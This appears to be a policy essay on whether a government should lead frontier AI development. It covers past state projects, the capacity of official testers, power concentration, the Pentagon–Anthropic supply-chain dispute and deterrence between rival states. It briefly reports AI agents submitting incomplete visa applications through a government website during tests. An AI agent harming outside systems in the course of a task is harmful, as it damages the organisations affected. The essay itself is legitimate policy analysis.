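The economist Sebastien Laye contrasts AI with both earlier programmes in the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025). Private companies were essential to those programmes, he writes, but the government planned and coordinated the work and seldom bought components off the shelf. Nobody in government has a comparable role in AI. The best-known researchers work for a few companies, and nearly all the leading teams trace their origins to Google DeepMind or OpenAI. A general who took over one of these companies would depend on its staff to explain their work.

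### Which past projects resemble AI

Laye's preferred model is Operation Warp Speed, which the American government launched in May 2020 to develop Covid-19 vaccines quickly. The government backed six vaccines, paying for doses, and in some cases for trials and factories, before anybody knew which vaccines would work. Regulators authorised two of them in December. Officials didn't need to know how to make a vaccine, because trials with tens of thousands of volunteers would show whether each one worked.

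For AI, Laye would have the government set definitions and tests, fund some ambitious research, coordinate computing power and protect the companies from spies. He is certain that a year of this would produce AI that can do ten years of AI research in one year. The vaccine programme doesn't justify that confidence, because it started with years of earlier research and a standard procedure for trials. METR estimates that Anthropic was moving at only about twice its earlier speed in October 2026, after much more than a year of enormous private investment.

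Governments have also run technology projects badly. In 2005 the FBI abandoned its Virtual Case File, a system meant to replace paper records, after spending about $170 million. The bureau had kept changing its requirements and managed the contractor poorly. The federal health-insurance website HealthCare.gov broke down on its first day in October 2013, and only six people enrolled that day. Dozens of contractors had worked on the site, and nobody was clearly responsible for making the parts fit together.

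A more relevant example is the ten-year project that Japan's trade ministry began in 1982 to build "fifth-generation" computers that could reason. The ministry brought researchers from the leading electronics companies into one institute and committed them to logic programming, which represents knowledge as formal rules, and to specialised machines to run it. Ordinary computers improved so quickly that they overtook the specialised ones, and the project produced little that anyone wanted to buy.

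Making AI models more capable resembles the successful projects in some ways, in that developers can measure progress, several companies know how to achieve it, and more money and equipment have so far helped. A government that wanted only a more powerful model could probably get one by paying for it, as happened with vaccines. But a project lasting several years might commit to a method just before somebody found a better one, as the Japanese project did. Chessen and Martell would reduce that risk by having the government fund technical approaches that companies neglect. They also think the atomic bomb is a poor precedent because it had a single use, while AI has many.

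It is harder to tell whether an AI model is safe than whether a vaccine works or a Moon landing has succeeded. Researchers can test a vaccine by counting who falls ill in a trial, but nobody has an equally convincing test of whether a model far more capable than its makers will stay under control. A government therefore cannot simply promise to pay for the first model that passes.

Examples like these also distort the picture of the average government project, because people remember the Moon landing and the worst disasters and forget the ordinary projects in between. Private companies often cancel failed projects too, but those failures get less attention because no congressional hearing publicises them.

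According to the Washington Examiner, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, held a workshop in 2025 with six professional forecasters and five experts on AI policy. They discussed what the government might do as AI approached the same tenfold acceleration of research that Laye hopes for. They saw advantages in state leadership, particularly for coordination and security, but seriously doubted that the government could manage AI development directly on a Cold War scale, because the companies were too well established and the field's experts too specialised and scattered. The participants agreed more readily that developers needed the state's help against foreign spies.

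Laye says the exercise "confirmed" that a second Manhattan Project was not feasible, but eleven people's doubts can't confirm that. Part of his reasoning is also about whether the government would be willing to run such a project, since he cites the administration's view of the government's role in the economy. That view has proved flexible, as within eighteen months the same administration had bought stakes in dozens of companies and imposed export controls on AI models.

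### The government's own experts

The best current evidence of what government experts can do comes from the offices that test AI models. The American office, part of the Commerce Department, began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence because President Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "AI". Britain's equivalent is the AI Security Institute.

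CAISI is much smaller than the British institute. FedScoop reports that CAISI received $10 million in 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts this at about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The funding ratios differ because Transformer counts a government loan that raised CAISI's funds to about $15 million. Both imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

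IFP, an American policy institute, estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year, about the price of one F-35 fighter jet, to do all its tasks under the Trump administration's AI plan. A minimal version would cost $26 million. If the United States spent the same share of its government budget on this work as Britain does, CAISI would get $850 million. A bill in the House of Representatives would provide $20 million, although FedScoop quotes its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, as saying the real need is closer to $100 million.

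Pay is another difficulty. IFP assumes a salary of about $195,000 for technical staff, at the top of the ordinary federal scale, and says senior researchers would need more. Most of the British institute's job offers are between £65,000 and £145,000, plus a generous pension. Leading AI companies can pay several times as much. Even so, some experts will evidently accept less money for work they think matters. Both offices have attracted respected people, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and is now CAISI's head of AI safety.

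They may be less willing to accept political interference. Transformer reports that in April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. His successor resigned after a few months, and AP found in November that the centre still had no permanent leader. The America First Policy Institute, a group friendly to the administration, asks Congress in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* to protect the centre's work from political turnover.

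### What official testers can judge

Testing a model takes skill and a lot of computing power. IFP explains that testers must try different software tools around the model to find the limit of what it can do. They then read through hundreds of pages of its working to see whether it solved a problem by brute force or failed because the question was faulty. The British institute warned in July that low-budget tests can make a model look less dangerous than it is, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

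The British institute has a stronger public record than CAISI. According to the annual report of DSIT, its parent ministry, the institute has more than 100 technical staff, has tested over 30 advanced models and has access agreements with the major developers. A ministry will naturally praise its own institute, but the developers' documents support the comparison. Transformer found that OpenAI's published account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's account of Mythos and Fable both list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISI.

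In June, the administration stopped CAISI from releasing its test reports, and Senator Budd's office (2026) wrote to two White House officials that month about the reported order. Outsiders therefore can't tell how good CAISI's work is, and it may have found weaknesses that nobody has published.

These results show that a government can find dangerous abilities and weak safeguards in models that companies have nearly finished. Running a project safely would also require officials to decide whether to continue a training run when the evidence is unclear. Neither institute has publicly shown that it can do this, and the developers are not reliably good at it either.

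Good advice also has to reach the people making decisions. CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June 2026 export controls, but Transformer describes the controls as the result of a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. CAISI's findings seem to have had little effect, and no official or company has a legal duty to follow them.

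### Speed and the Super Intelligence Force

The American government imposed the June export controls abruptly, but it is slower to prepare. IFP recounts that after Anthropic released Mythos, the White House hurriedly set up a task force and financial officials called an impromptu meeting with bank executives. Weeks later, the agency that defends critical infrastructure from hackers still lacked access to the model. Officials had also drawn up their 2027 budget request of $27 million for CAISI before Mythos appeared, so it was out of date before Congress could vote on it.

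President Trump's main attempt to coordinate the government's work is the Super Intelligence Force, which he announced on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* names the other leaders as Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, a senior defence official; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. They have experience of law, technology companies and investment, but none of them is an AI researcher.

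*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. It had 120 days, until about mid-February, to settle how the government should handle AI. It asked the president's science advisers for a report on risks but did not discuss new laws or rules. Michael is to build a system through which developers would warn the government about break-ins and other incidents.

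Its first case concerned Anthropic agents that had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during tests between May and August. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Clayton said that officials had immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations repair their systems, and that the Force was considering compulsory reporting.

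National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes a Justice Department group, announced on 5 November, that will coordinate investigations and prosecutions involving AI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. This could bring technical advice closer to the president, but critics who spoke to AP fear that the move will let politicians alter or suppress CAISI's findings.

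On 3 December members of the Force met the six companies that had signed the White House Accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to form an internal monitoring team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January, as is the first meeting of a board committee to review compliance.

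This is a reasonable amount of coordination for two months, but the companies will do most of the work and the Force has no role in deciding what they build. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* says it will not function as a research laboratory. The Force has not tried to run a project, so it is weak evidence about whether the government could. It does show how much the government still has to set up, since in late 2026 officials were only starting to build a system for learning about accidents.

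### Security

Governments seem better suited to guarding against spies than to any other part of frontier AI development. They have intelligence agencies, secure buildings and legal powers to vet staff, and even the sceptical forecasters wanted the state involved in this work.

Governments have a mixed record on security. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union from inside Los Alamos, one of the most closely guarded laboratories in the world. In 2015 the American government admitted that hackers had taken background-check records on about 21.5 million people from its personnel office. More recently, AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that governments and companies around the world shut down websites on 22 October after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a common programming language.

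An ordinary government website is much easier to attack than a secret laboratory, so the last two cases are weak evidence of how well a national project would protect its weights. The Fuchs case is more relevant because he had passed the vetting. A government project would probably be harder to steal from than today's companies, but nobody could rely on it to keep its secrets for more than a few years.

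### Buying, borrowing and building

Supporters of government leadership reply that the state can acquire the abilities it lacks. It can buy them through contracts, as it did for the atomic bomb and the Moon rocket. It can also bring in people temporarily, and IFP mentions assignments from outside government and from other agencies. After HealthCare.gov failed, engineers from Google and elsewhere came to help, and the site worked for most users within about two months of the failure.

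A government can also build its own expertise. Britain's institute grew from nothing to more than 100 technical staff in under three years. Professional Security's *Budget comments* reports that the October budget gave it another £120 million and set aside £40 million for a new unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents. Three years is fast for a government, but AI changes a lot in that time, so building expertise helps only if it starts well before a crisis.

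A state that buys from contractors may come to depend on companies it cannot control. In June 2025, during a quarrel with Trump, Elon Musk said that SpaceX would begin to retire its Dragon capsule, then NASA's only American means of taking astronauts to the space station. Musk withdrew the threat within hours, but NASA could not have replaced the capsule if he had carried it out.

Officials could depend more on an AI contractor than Groves did on DuPont. The contractor would train the model, run most of the tests and explain any failures, so officials without their own experts would have to trust what it said about safety. They might formally direct the project while the contractor's managers made the important choices. With DuPont, the government owned the reactors and had independent physicists who could check the company's work.

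A government could copy some of those arrangements for much less than the cost of Apollo. It could keep the weights and computers in its own buildings and hire enough testers to check the contractor's claims. It would also want a second supplier. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in early 2026, OpenAI signed a contract within hours, which greatly weakened Anthropic's bargaining position. A national project that merged the leading developers to pool their chips would leave the government without an alternative supplier.

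## Whether a government project would concentrate power more than companies do

A merger that left officials with only one supplier would also leave everyone else with only one developer. Critics of government-led development think the second problem is the bigger danger, because the combined project would have no rivals and would belong to the government that was supposed to police it.

### The same argument applied to the state

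The case against an unaccountable developer rests on three premises, about a decisive lead, secrecy and the leaders' motives. None of them depends on who owns the project. A president, a general or the director of a national laboratory could have unchecked control of AI as easily as a chief executive, so anyone who accepts the argument against companies has to apply it to a state project too.

Two of the premises are stronger for a government project. A company would have to get past the army and the police, while a state project starts with both on its side. A state can also enforce secrecy more easily, because employees can go to prison for revealing classified information but risk only a lawsuit for revealing a company's secrets. The premise about motives is roughly as strong for governments as for companies, and Hibbard applied it to governments too.

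Supporters of a state project reply that a democracy already has voters, judges, legislators and inspectors who are meant to restrain the state. If these people could inspect the project and stop it, the project would be accountable and the argument would no longer apply. The dispute is therefore about how well these checks work when the state builds something powerful in secret.

### What a merger would remove

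The developers and the government can now restrain each other, as the June export controls and Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms showed. Developers also employ people who could recognise a hidden loyalty in a rival's model. If the leading developers were merged under the executive branch, all these people would work for the executive branch. A researcher who suspected the project's director would have to report him to the government that appointed him, and a regulator who wanted to halt the project would answer to the president who ordered it.

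Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Rose Hadshar, Tom Davidson and colleagues, adds two less obvious effects of having a single project. Companies with rivals have to sell their best systems to keep up, whereas a sole project could keep its best systems to itself, leaving the rest of the world with much weaker AI. A sole project could also become close to the president, who doesn't have time to be close to several developers, and would then gain resources unrelated to AI.

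The authors also compare one project with several on racing and security. A single project would end the race between Western companies, but they doubt this would achieve much, because teams inside the project might still compete and regulation could slow separate companies down. Competition can also improve safety, because developers examine one another's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. The effect on the race with China is unclear. Pooling American chips might create a lead large enough to allow a pause, but China might pool its own chips, and a government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would find it hard to defend a pause.

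A single project would have fewer systems to secure and more money to spend on security. But some weaknesses grow with the number of employees and buildings, so a very large project could be easier to attack than several small ones. It would also be a more tempting target. The authors think a merger would do more to keep model weights from criminals and weaker states than from China, which has the skill and motive to try harder.

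Their overall view is that nobody should be confident that centralising would be good. Their best guess is that it would be harmful, because the extra concentration of power probably outweighs the benefits. They call the note rough and list several things that would change their minds:

- only a single project could keep its weights safe;
- regulation could not restrain the race between Western companies;
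- China could not speed up much in response, so the merger would increase the American lead;
- somebody designed a single project that shared its AI widely and could resist a coup;
- AI takeover, or the spread of extremely destructive technology, turned out to be a much greater danger than concentrated power;
- a good version of a single project was achievable and a good version of several was not;
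- centralisation was going to happen anyway.

The second condition looks closer to being met than it did in 2024, because two years later federal law still sets no common limits for developers. The fifth depends on the reader's own estimates. The authors put the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10 per cent, but somebody who put it at 50 per cent could accept the rest of their analysis and still prefer a single project, provided it would be safer.

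They reject the last condition, inevitability. Rising costs favour fewer projects, but if AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two developers could share the revenue and both cover their costs. They would also limit the leader's advantage by making it sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one, a measure that includes the gains from better methods. A rival that bought these weights would be about a year behind if effective computing power grew tenfold a year, but only a month behind if it grew tenfold a month. The leader's head start would therefore shrink as progress became faster, though somebody would still have to enforce the rule.

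### Counting the people who could refuse

Suppose a president orders that the AI used by the army and police secretly obey him. People could stop this by refusing only if he needed their cooperation and could not simply replace them. In October 1973, for example, President Nixon's attorney general and deputy attorney general both left office in one evening because they would not dismiss the prosecutor investigating him, but the third official he turned to dismissed the prosecutor.

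If three companies supply the AI and each company's systems can switch off the others', a president plotting to seize power needs all three to cooperate, so any one of them can stop him. A regulator whose approval is compulsory is a fourth check, but only if the president cannot dismiss its head. With one contractor, he has only one company to persuade. In a state project, the director, the engineers and the testers all work for the president, so there is no independent check unless Congress has created a safety board whose members he cannot remove.

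Some abuses need only one willing supplier. A president who wanted AI to search his opponents' private messages could go from company to company until one agreed. For illustration, the table assumes that each company or independent body would refuse half the time and decide independently of the others.

| Arrangement | Refusals that count | Success of an order that needs every supplier | Success of an order that needs one supplier |
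|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies, regulator controlled by the president | 3 | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| Three companies, independent regulator | 4 | 6% | 44% |
| One contractor | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| State project, no independent board | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| State project, independent board | 1 | 50% | 50% |

Competition protects well against a plot that has to control every system, but very little against an abuse that one company can carry out alone. For that kind of abuse, three companies are more dangerous than a single contractor unless an independent regulator must also agree. The board halves the danger in a state project, which fits the authors' view that the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement is larger than the difference between the two arrangements.

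The figures overstate the risk from the state project in one respect, because a hundred engineers who resigned together would be hard to replace, at least until AI could do their work. They also understate the risk from the companies, because the president could threaten all three at once. If such pressure made every company give in 30 per cent of the time, the 12.5 per cent would rise to about 39 per cent.

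With three companies, three chief executives might plot to seize power for themselves. Each would have to get past the government and both rivals, so on the same assumptions each attempt would have a 12.5 per cent chance of success. Even if all three tried, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about a third. A sole contractor's chief executive would have to get past only the government, and would succeed half the time.

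### Elections, courts, legislators and inspectors

Voters cannot remove the chief executive of an AI company, so a government project has at least one check that a private one lacks. That check is limited, because American presidents face voters only every four years and cannot run for a third term, and voters can only punish what they know about.

Courts can act faster, but somebody has to bring a case. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a government surveillance programme because the lawyers and journalists who brought it could not prove that anyone was watching them. People harmed by a secret AI project might also struggle to prove that it affected them.

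Inspectors general are auditors who work inside government departments and report to Congress. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025. A federal judge later found the dismissals illegal but did not reinstate the inspectors.

Congress has the greatest formal power over the project, because the project could not continue for long without the money Congress provides. Legislators can also question officials under oath and change the law. But they need to know what they are funding, and nearly all of them did not know this during the Manhattan Project, the usual model for a national AI project.

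### The bomb that Congress paid for

At the end of 1942 Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American wartime research, told President Roosevelt that building an atomic bomb would cost about $400 million. *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget* (Wellerstein 2011) quotes Bush's warning that defending the request before a committee "would be ruinous to the essential secrecy". Bush also feared that the committee would dismiss the bomb as science fiction. The project eventually cost about $2 billion.

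Manhattan Project officials at first used money that Congress had given the army's engineers for other work, but by 1944 they needed more. The reporter Catie Edmondson told Statecraft, in *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, that they obtained $800 million under the heading "expediting production" after telling only seven or eight members of Congress what it was for. One senator learned of the secret meeting by telephone an hour beforehand and was ordered not to tell his staff where he was going. Edmondson read the debates on the bill and found nobody who asked about the clause.

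Members of Congress who did ask about the project got limited answers. In February 1945 the under-secretary of war, Patterson (1945), reported in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* that he had asked a House subcommittee for more money, told it that the project had spent $1.2 billion, and declined to answer several other questions. The subcommittee did not object. Albert Engel, a congressman who investigated military waste, was angry and threatened to demand an inquiry. Patterson told Engel and two colleagues that he himself did not know the nature of the project. He then recommended showing Engel a rough list of spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy him "for the time being".

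In June 1943, when Senator Harry Truman's committee on military contracts began asking about land near Pasco, Washington, the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, asked him to leave the site alone. Truman agreed, on the understanding that Stimson would take full responsibility. The Department of Energy's *Harry S. Truman* says he did not know the Manhattan Project existed until Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945, nearly three months after Truman became vice-president. But Wellerstein writes that Truman had worked out some of its purpose as a senator and even told a constituent. Either way, nobody had told him enough to judge the project, although he was next in line to command it.

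Truman's first full briefing, on 25 April, lasted no more than 45 minutes. General Groves brought a 23-page report, and Truman complained that he did not like reading papers. Groves later said that Truman's part in the bombing of Japan was deciding not to interfere with existing plans. Stimson gave the formal approval and Truman signed nothing, according to *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, from The President and the Bomb.

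*What You May Not Know About Truman*, Wellerstein's summary of his 2025 book, goes further. It argues that Truman probably thought Hiroshima was a military base, learned otherwise two days after the attack, and had no warning that a second bomb would follow so soon. On 10 August, the day after the Nagasaki bombing, Truman ordered that nobody drop another atomic bomb without his permission. Wellerstein accepts that most scholars read the evidence differently. If he is right, even the elected head of the government did not control the project until it had destroyed two cities.

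The Manhattan Project shows that a democracy can spend $2 billion and employ 120,000 people on a weapon while almost none of its legislators know what it is. Congress could have refused the money, but most members didn't know enough to judge whether they should. Groves and Stimson had a good reason to hide the bomb from Germany, and they did not use it to seize power. Some of the secrecy was also Congress's own choice. Edmondson recounts that House Speaker Sam Rayburn found a reporter who had learned of the $800 million and persuaded him not to publish.

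The secrecy worked better against Congress than against spies. Soviet intelligence was receiving reports on the bomb while the vice-president officially knew nothing about it. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) notes that the project led to more than 1,500 leak investigations and became a template for later secret programmes. Congress has had permanent intelligence committees since the 1970s, so a few members would probably know more about an AI project than Engel did about the bomb. Edmondson thinks senior members of such committees tend to keep secrets, which makes officials more willing to confide in them but leaves other members less able to learn anything.

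### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The 2026 dispute over Claude shows what happens when the state makes demands of an AI developer that is still a separate company. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the court's opinion, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national-security customers but still prohibited two uses, "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, and on 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept. He had also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, but after Anthropic refused on 26 February, he instead formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk on 3 March. That label allows the Pentagon to exclude a product from its own systems and from contractors' work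 for it. Three days after the declaration, the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The Pentagon argued that it could not rely on a model whose maker might stop it from working. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says the Pentagon's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's claim that a possible operation would break its terms. Officials feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during a battle. Anthropic answered that the government was punishing it for its views on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and had denied it the legally required notice and chance to respond.

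Two courts reached opposite results because they applied different laws. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled against the Pentagon under a law that requires evidence of a hostile motive. She found that officials had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under a 2018 law that it thought required no such motive. The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but held that the risk depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, did not think the law treated a contractor's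 honest enforcement of its restrictions as a supply-chain risk.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later Morse predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

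The Pentagon has a serious point about who should decide, since nobody elected Anthropic. People who fear a corporate coup ought to dislike a developer's power to quietly change what an army's AI will do. Henderson's distinction partly answers this, because a restriction that a company writes into its contract is open to challenge, unlike a hidden one. It would be better still if Congress decided when the armed forces may use AI for surveillance or killing, because legislators answer to the public in a way that neither Hegseth nor Amodei does.

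Because Anthropic was outside the government, it could refuse, explain its refusal to the public and sue. The head of a laboratory in a state project who objected to the same uses would have found all of this harder, because Hegseth could have replaced him and classification might have kept the dispute secret. But Anthropic's refusal did not deny the Pentagon the technology, because OpenAI agreed to supply it. Since the Pentagon needed only one supplier, competition between companies made its order easier to fulfil.

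The courts reviewed the decision, and one ruled against the government, but they were slow by the standards of AI development. The 180 days for removing Claude ended on 2 September, more than three weeks before the appeals court ruled. The Washington court also resolved doubts about the law in the government's favour because the case concerned national security. Judges would probably have more such doubts about a secret AI project.

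### Safeguards inside a state project

People who want or expect a state project could try to build the missing checks into it, for example by dividing control. Forethought suggests that the project might only train the basic models and test their safety. It would have to share models nearly as good as its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. The project could not earn money, buy advertising, invest in the media or lobby politicians. A board with powers set by Congress would divide control further.

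The authors doubt that such rules would last. A company loses customers if it stops selling good products, but a state project that stopped sharing its models would only be breaking a policy, and by then it might be powerful enough to ignore complaints.

The history of nuclear weapons gives them some support. In 1946 Congress gave custody of the bombs to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, so that the armed forces could not use them without the president's permission. Truman defended this arrangement in 1948, when he told military leaders that the bomb was not a military weapon. In April 1951, fearing that Chinese and Soviet forces would drive the Americans out of Korea, he transferred a few complete bombs to the military without first consulting the commission. Its chairman, Gordon Dean, thought this ended the commission's responsibility for those bombs, according to *Memorandum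 from Belk to Bundy, May 15*.

By 1961 the stockpile had grown to about 18,000 weapons, and the military held 90 per cent of them. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb*, finds that civilian control ended through many small decisions rather than a single one. Crises made having bombs ready for use seem more urgent, and later commissioners resisted less. New designs also sealed the explosive core inside the bomb, so civilians could no longer store it separately. Wellerstein points out that designers could have kept the parts separable if civilian custody had been the priority. AI developers will make similar choices, such as whether a model can run without a key held by an outside body.

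Even at its strongest, civilian custody of nuclear weapons restrained generals but not presidents. Nobody else in the American government has a formal veto over a president's order to use nuclear weapons, so copying that system for AI would leave the president's orders unchecked. An AI board would need the power to refuse the president as well as the generals.

Another safeguard is to train the AI to refuse unlawful orders, whoever gives them. In a secret project, however, the executive's own lawyers would probably tell the AI what the law was. From 2006, a secret court allowed the National Security Agency to collect records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk, under a legal interpretation that the public could not read. A leak revealed the programme in 2013, and in 2015 a federal appeals court held that the law did not authorise it. An AI trained to allow any lawful use would have helped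 collect the records throughout if it had been shown the secret court's approval.

The limits could name forbidden acts instead, as Anthropic's two prohibitions did. That would leave less to interpretation, but the Pentagon case suggests that in an emergency, officials would say a model able to refuse could get people killed and would order the project's engineers to remove the restriction. The restriction would survive only if the engineers needed approval from people outside the executive branch to change it.

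Congress and the courts could also have the right to use models as capable as the executive's, and to send technical staff to examine the project's records and the instructions people give its AI. This right would have to be permanent. In 1945 Patterson proposed letting two senators and two congressmen tour the main atomic sites, provided they were people of "outstanding discretion and reliability". They could hardly have judged what the project intended to do from a guided tour.

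Secrecy would weaken this safeguard less than the others, because cleared staff can examine a secret project without publishing anything. An emergency would threaten it more, because the president could suspend the inspectors' access for a few weeks, which might be long enough to defeat the safeguard if AI were improving quickly. A stricter design would shut down the largest computers unless the inspectors regularly confirmed that they still had access, so shutting the inspectors out would also halt the work. Congress would have to accept the risk of a real attack while the computers were off.

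Custody is also much harder to verify for AI than for bombs. When Truman moved the bombs in 1951, he called Dean to his office to explain, and the military then had to ship them to Guam. An official could take a model out of a board's custody by copying the weights and leaving the originals where inspectors expected to find them.

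## Whether a national project would lead states to fight for dominance

American inspectors might not notice that an official had copied a model, and officials in Beijing would find it even harder to learn what an American project was doing. They could not question its managers, cut off its money or vote out the president who ordered it. Even a project that answered fully to Americans would therefore be unaccountable, in Bovens's sense, to the other 96 per cent of the world's people. Their governments might fear it for the same reasons that some Americans fear a secretive company, and several of those governments have nuclear weapons. They could learn the project's purpose from the public record if it followed the advice of the US commission that recommended racing to AGI.

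### Why a race might defeat itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that anyone who holds two beliefs that motivate a race to superintelligence has good reason not to race. The first belief is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that governments understand this, behave rationally and care above all about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both beliefs for the sake of argument.

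The advantage would have to arrive suddenly, because if AI improved gradually, other states could keep up or interfere. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, since America could not dominate a country that could still destroy its cities. A rival that expected such an advantage would see an American project as a threat to its existence. It might attack before the project was finished, by hacking, with conventional weapons or even with small nuclear weapons, and hope that the war stayed limited. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about AI races in which the states that were behind regularly fought.

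They consider three ways in which the United States might race without a serious risk of war:

- Its rivals might not realise how important superintelligence is. But then they would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either.
- It might hide the project. But other countries could monitor its construction, electricity use, supply chains and researchers.
- Its rivals might think they could win, and so prefer racing to attacking. But then the race would be close, and nobody would have time to spare for safety.

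Espionage creates a similar problem. If rivals can steal the project's work, the American lead disappears, and if they cannot, they have more reason to attack.

A state that avoided war would still have to control the AI it had built. A system able to defeat every army would be the worst kind to lose control of, and sudden progress would leave little time to learn how to control it. If the state did keep control, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a democracy that won the contest for dominance would probably not remain a democracy.

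Their argument works well against someone who holds both beliefs in full, but less well against someone who thinks superintelligence would bring a large but incomplete advantage, enough to harm the state that came second but not enough to justify a nuclear war. Governments may also fail to understand what is happening. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect officials with no experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction, which would make a preventive war less likely. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligent opponent.

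### Keeping the peace by threatening sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang start from the same fear in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), but they want to use it as a deterrent. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state is threatened whenever a rival approaches superintelligence, because the rival could either use the system to dominate everyone else or fail to control it and endanger everyone. They therefore expect other states to disable the project instead of waiting, by secretly spoiling its training runs, hacking it or bombing its data centres. They believe this threat will stop any state from openly trying for dominance.

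They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that nuclear powers threaten. Their strategy also includes keeping advanced chips away from dangerous users and making sure the United States does not fall behind.

The two arguments make different demands on what rivals can see, when they can act and how the victim would respond:

| | *The Manhattan Trap* | *Superintelligence Strategy* |
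|---|---|---|
| Visibility | A project this large is too big to hide | Rivals can follow its progress closely enough to know when to act |
| Timing | The advantage arrives suddenly, but rivals see it coming in time to attack | A project becomes intolerable while it is still weak enough to stop |
| Retaliation | A limited attack might not provoke a nuclear response | Sabotage can stop a project without starting a war that would be worse |

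Critics have questioned all three demands. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than Hendrycks and his co-authors acknowledge. A satellite can photograph a data centre but not the model inside it. Rendall and colleagues add that even the people who test AI often misjudge what it can do, so two governments might disagree about who was ahead and each expect to win a war. Katzke and Futerman's argument requires rivals to know much less, only that a project exists. But they admit that detecting a project would become harder if developers learned to train models across many sites or with far less computing power.

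In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a RAND project, Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through "a thousand incremental steps" and at different times in different fields, so there would be no obvious moment to attack. He fears that each side would watch the other so anxiously that a misunderstanding could start a war. If he is right that progress will be gradual, no state would gain the sudden advantage that Katzke and Futerman assume, but the case for racing would also be weaker.

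Mazarr doubts that the threat is credible. He says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. A country might rely on hacking instead, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that if projects learned to resist hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attacks would be left, which would be dangerously unstable. Wildeford is also skeptical, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*.

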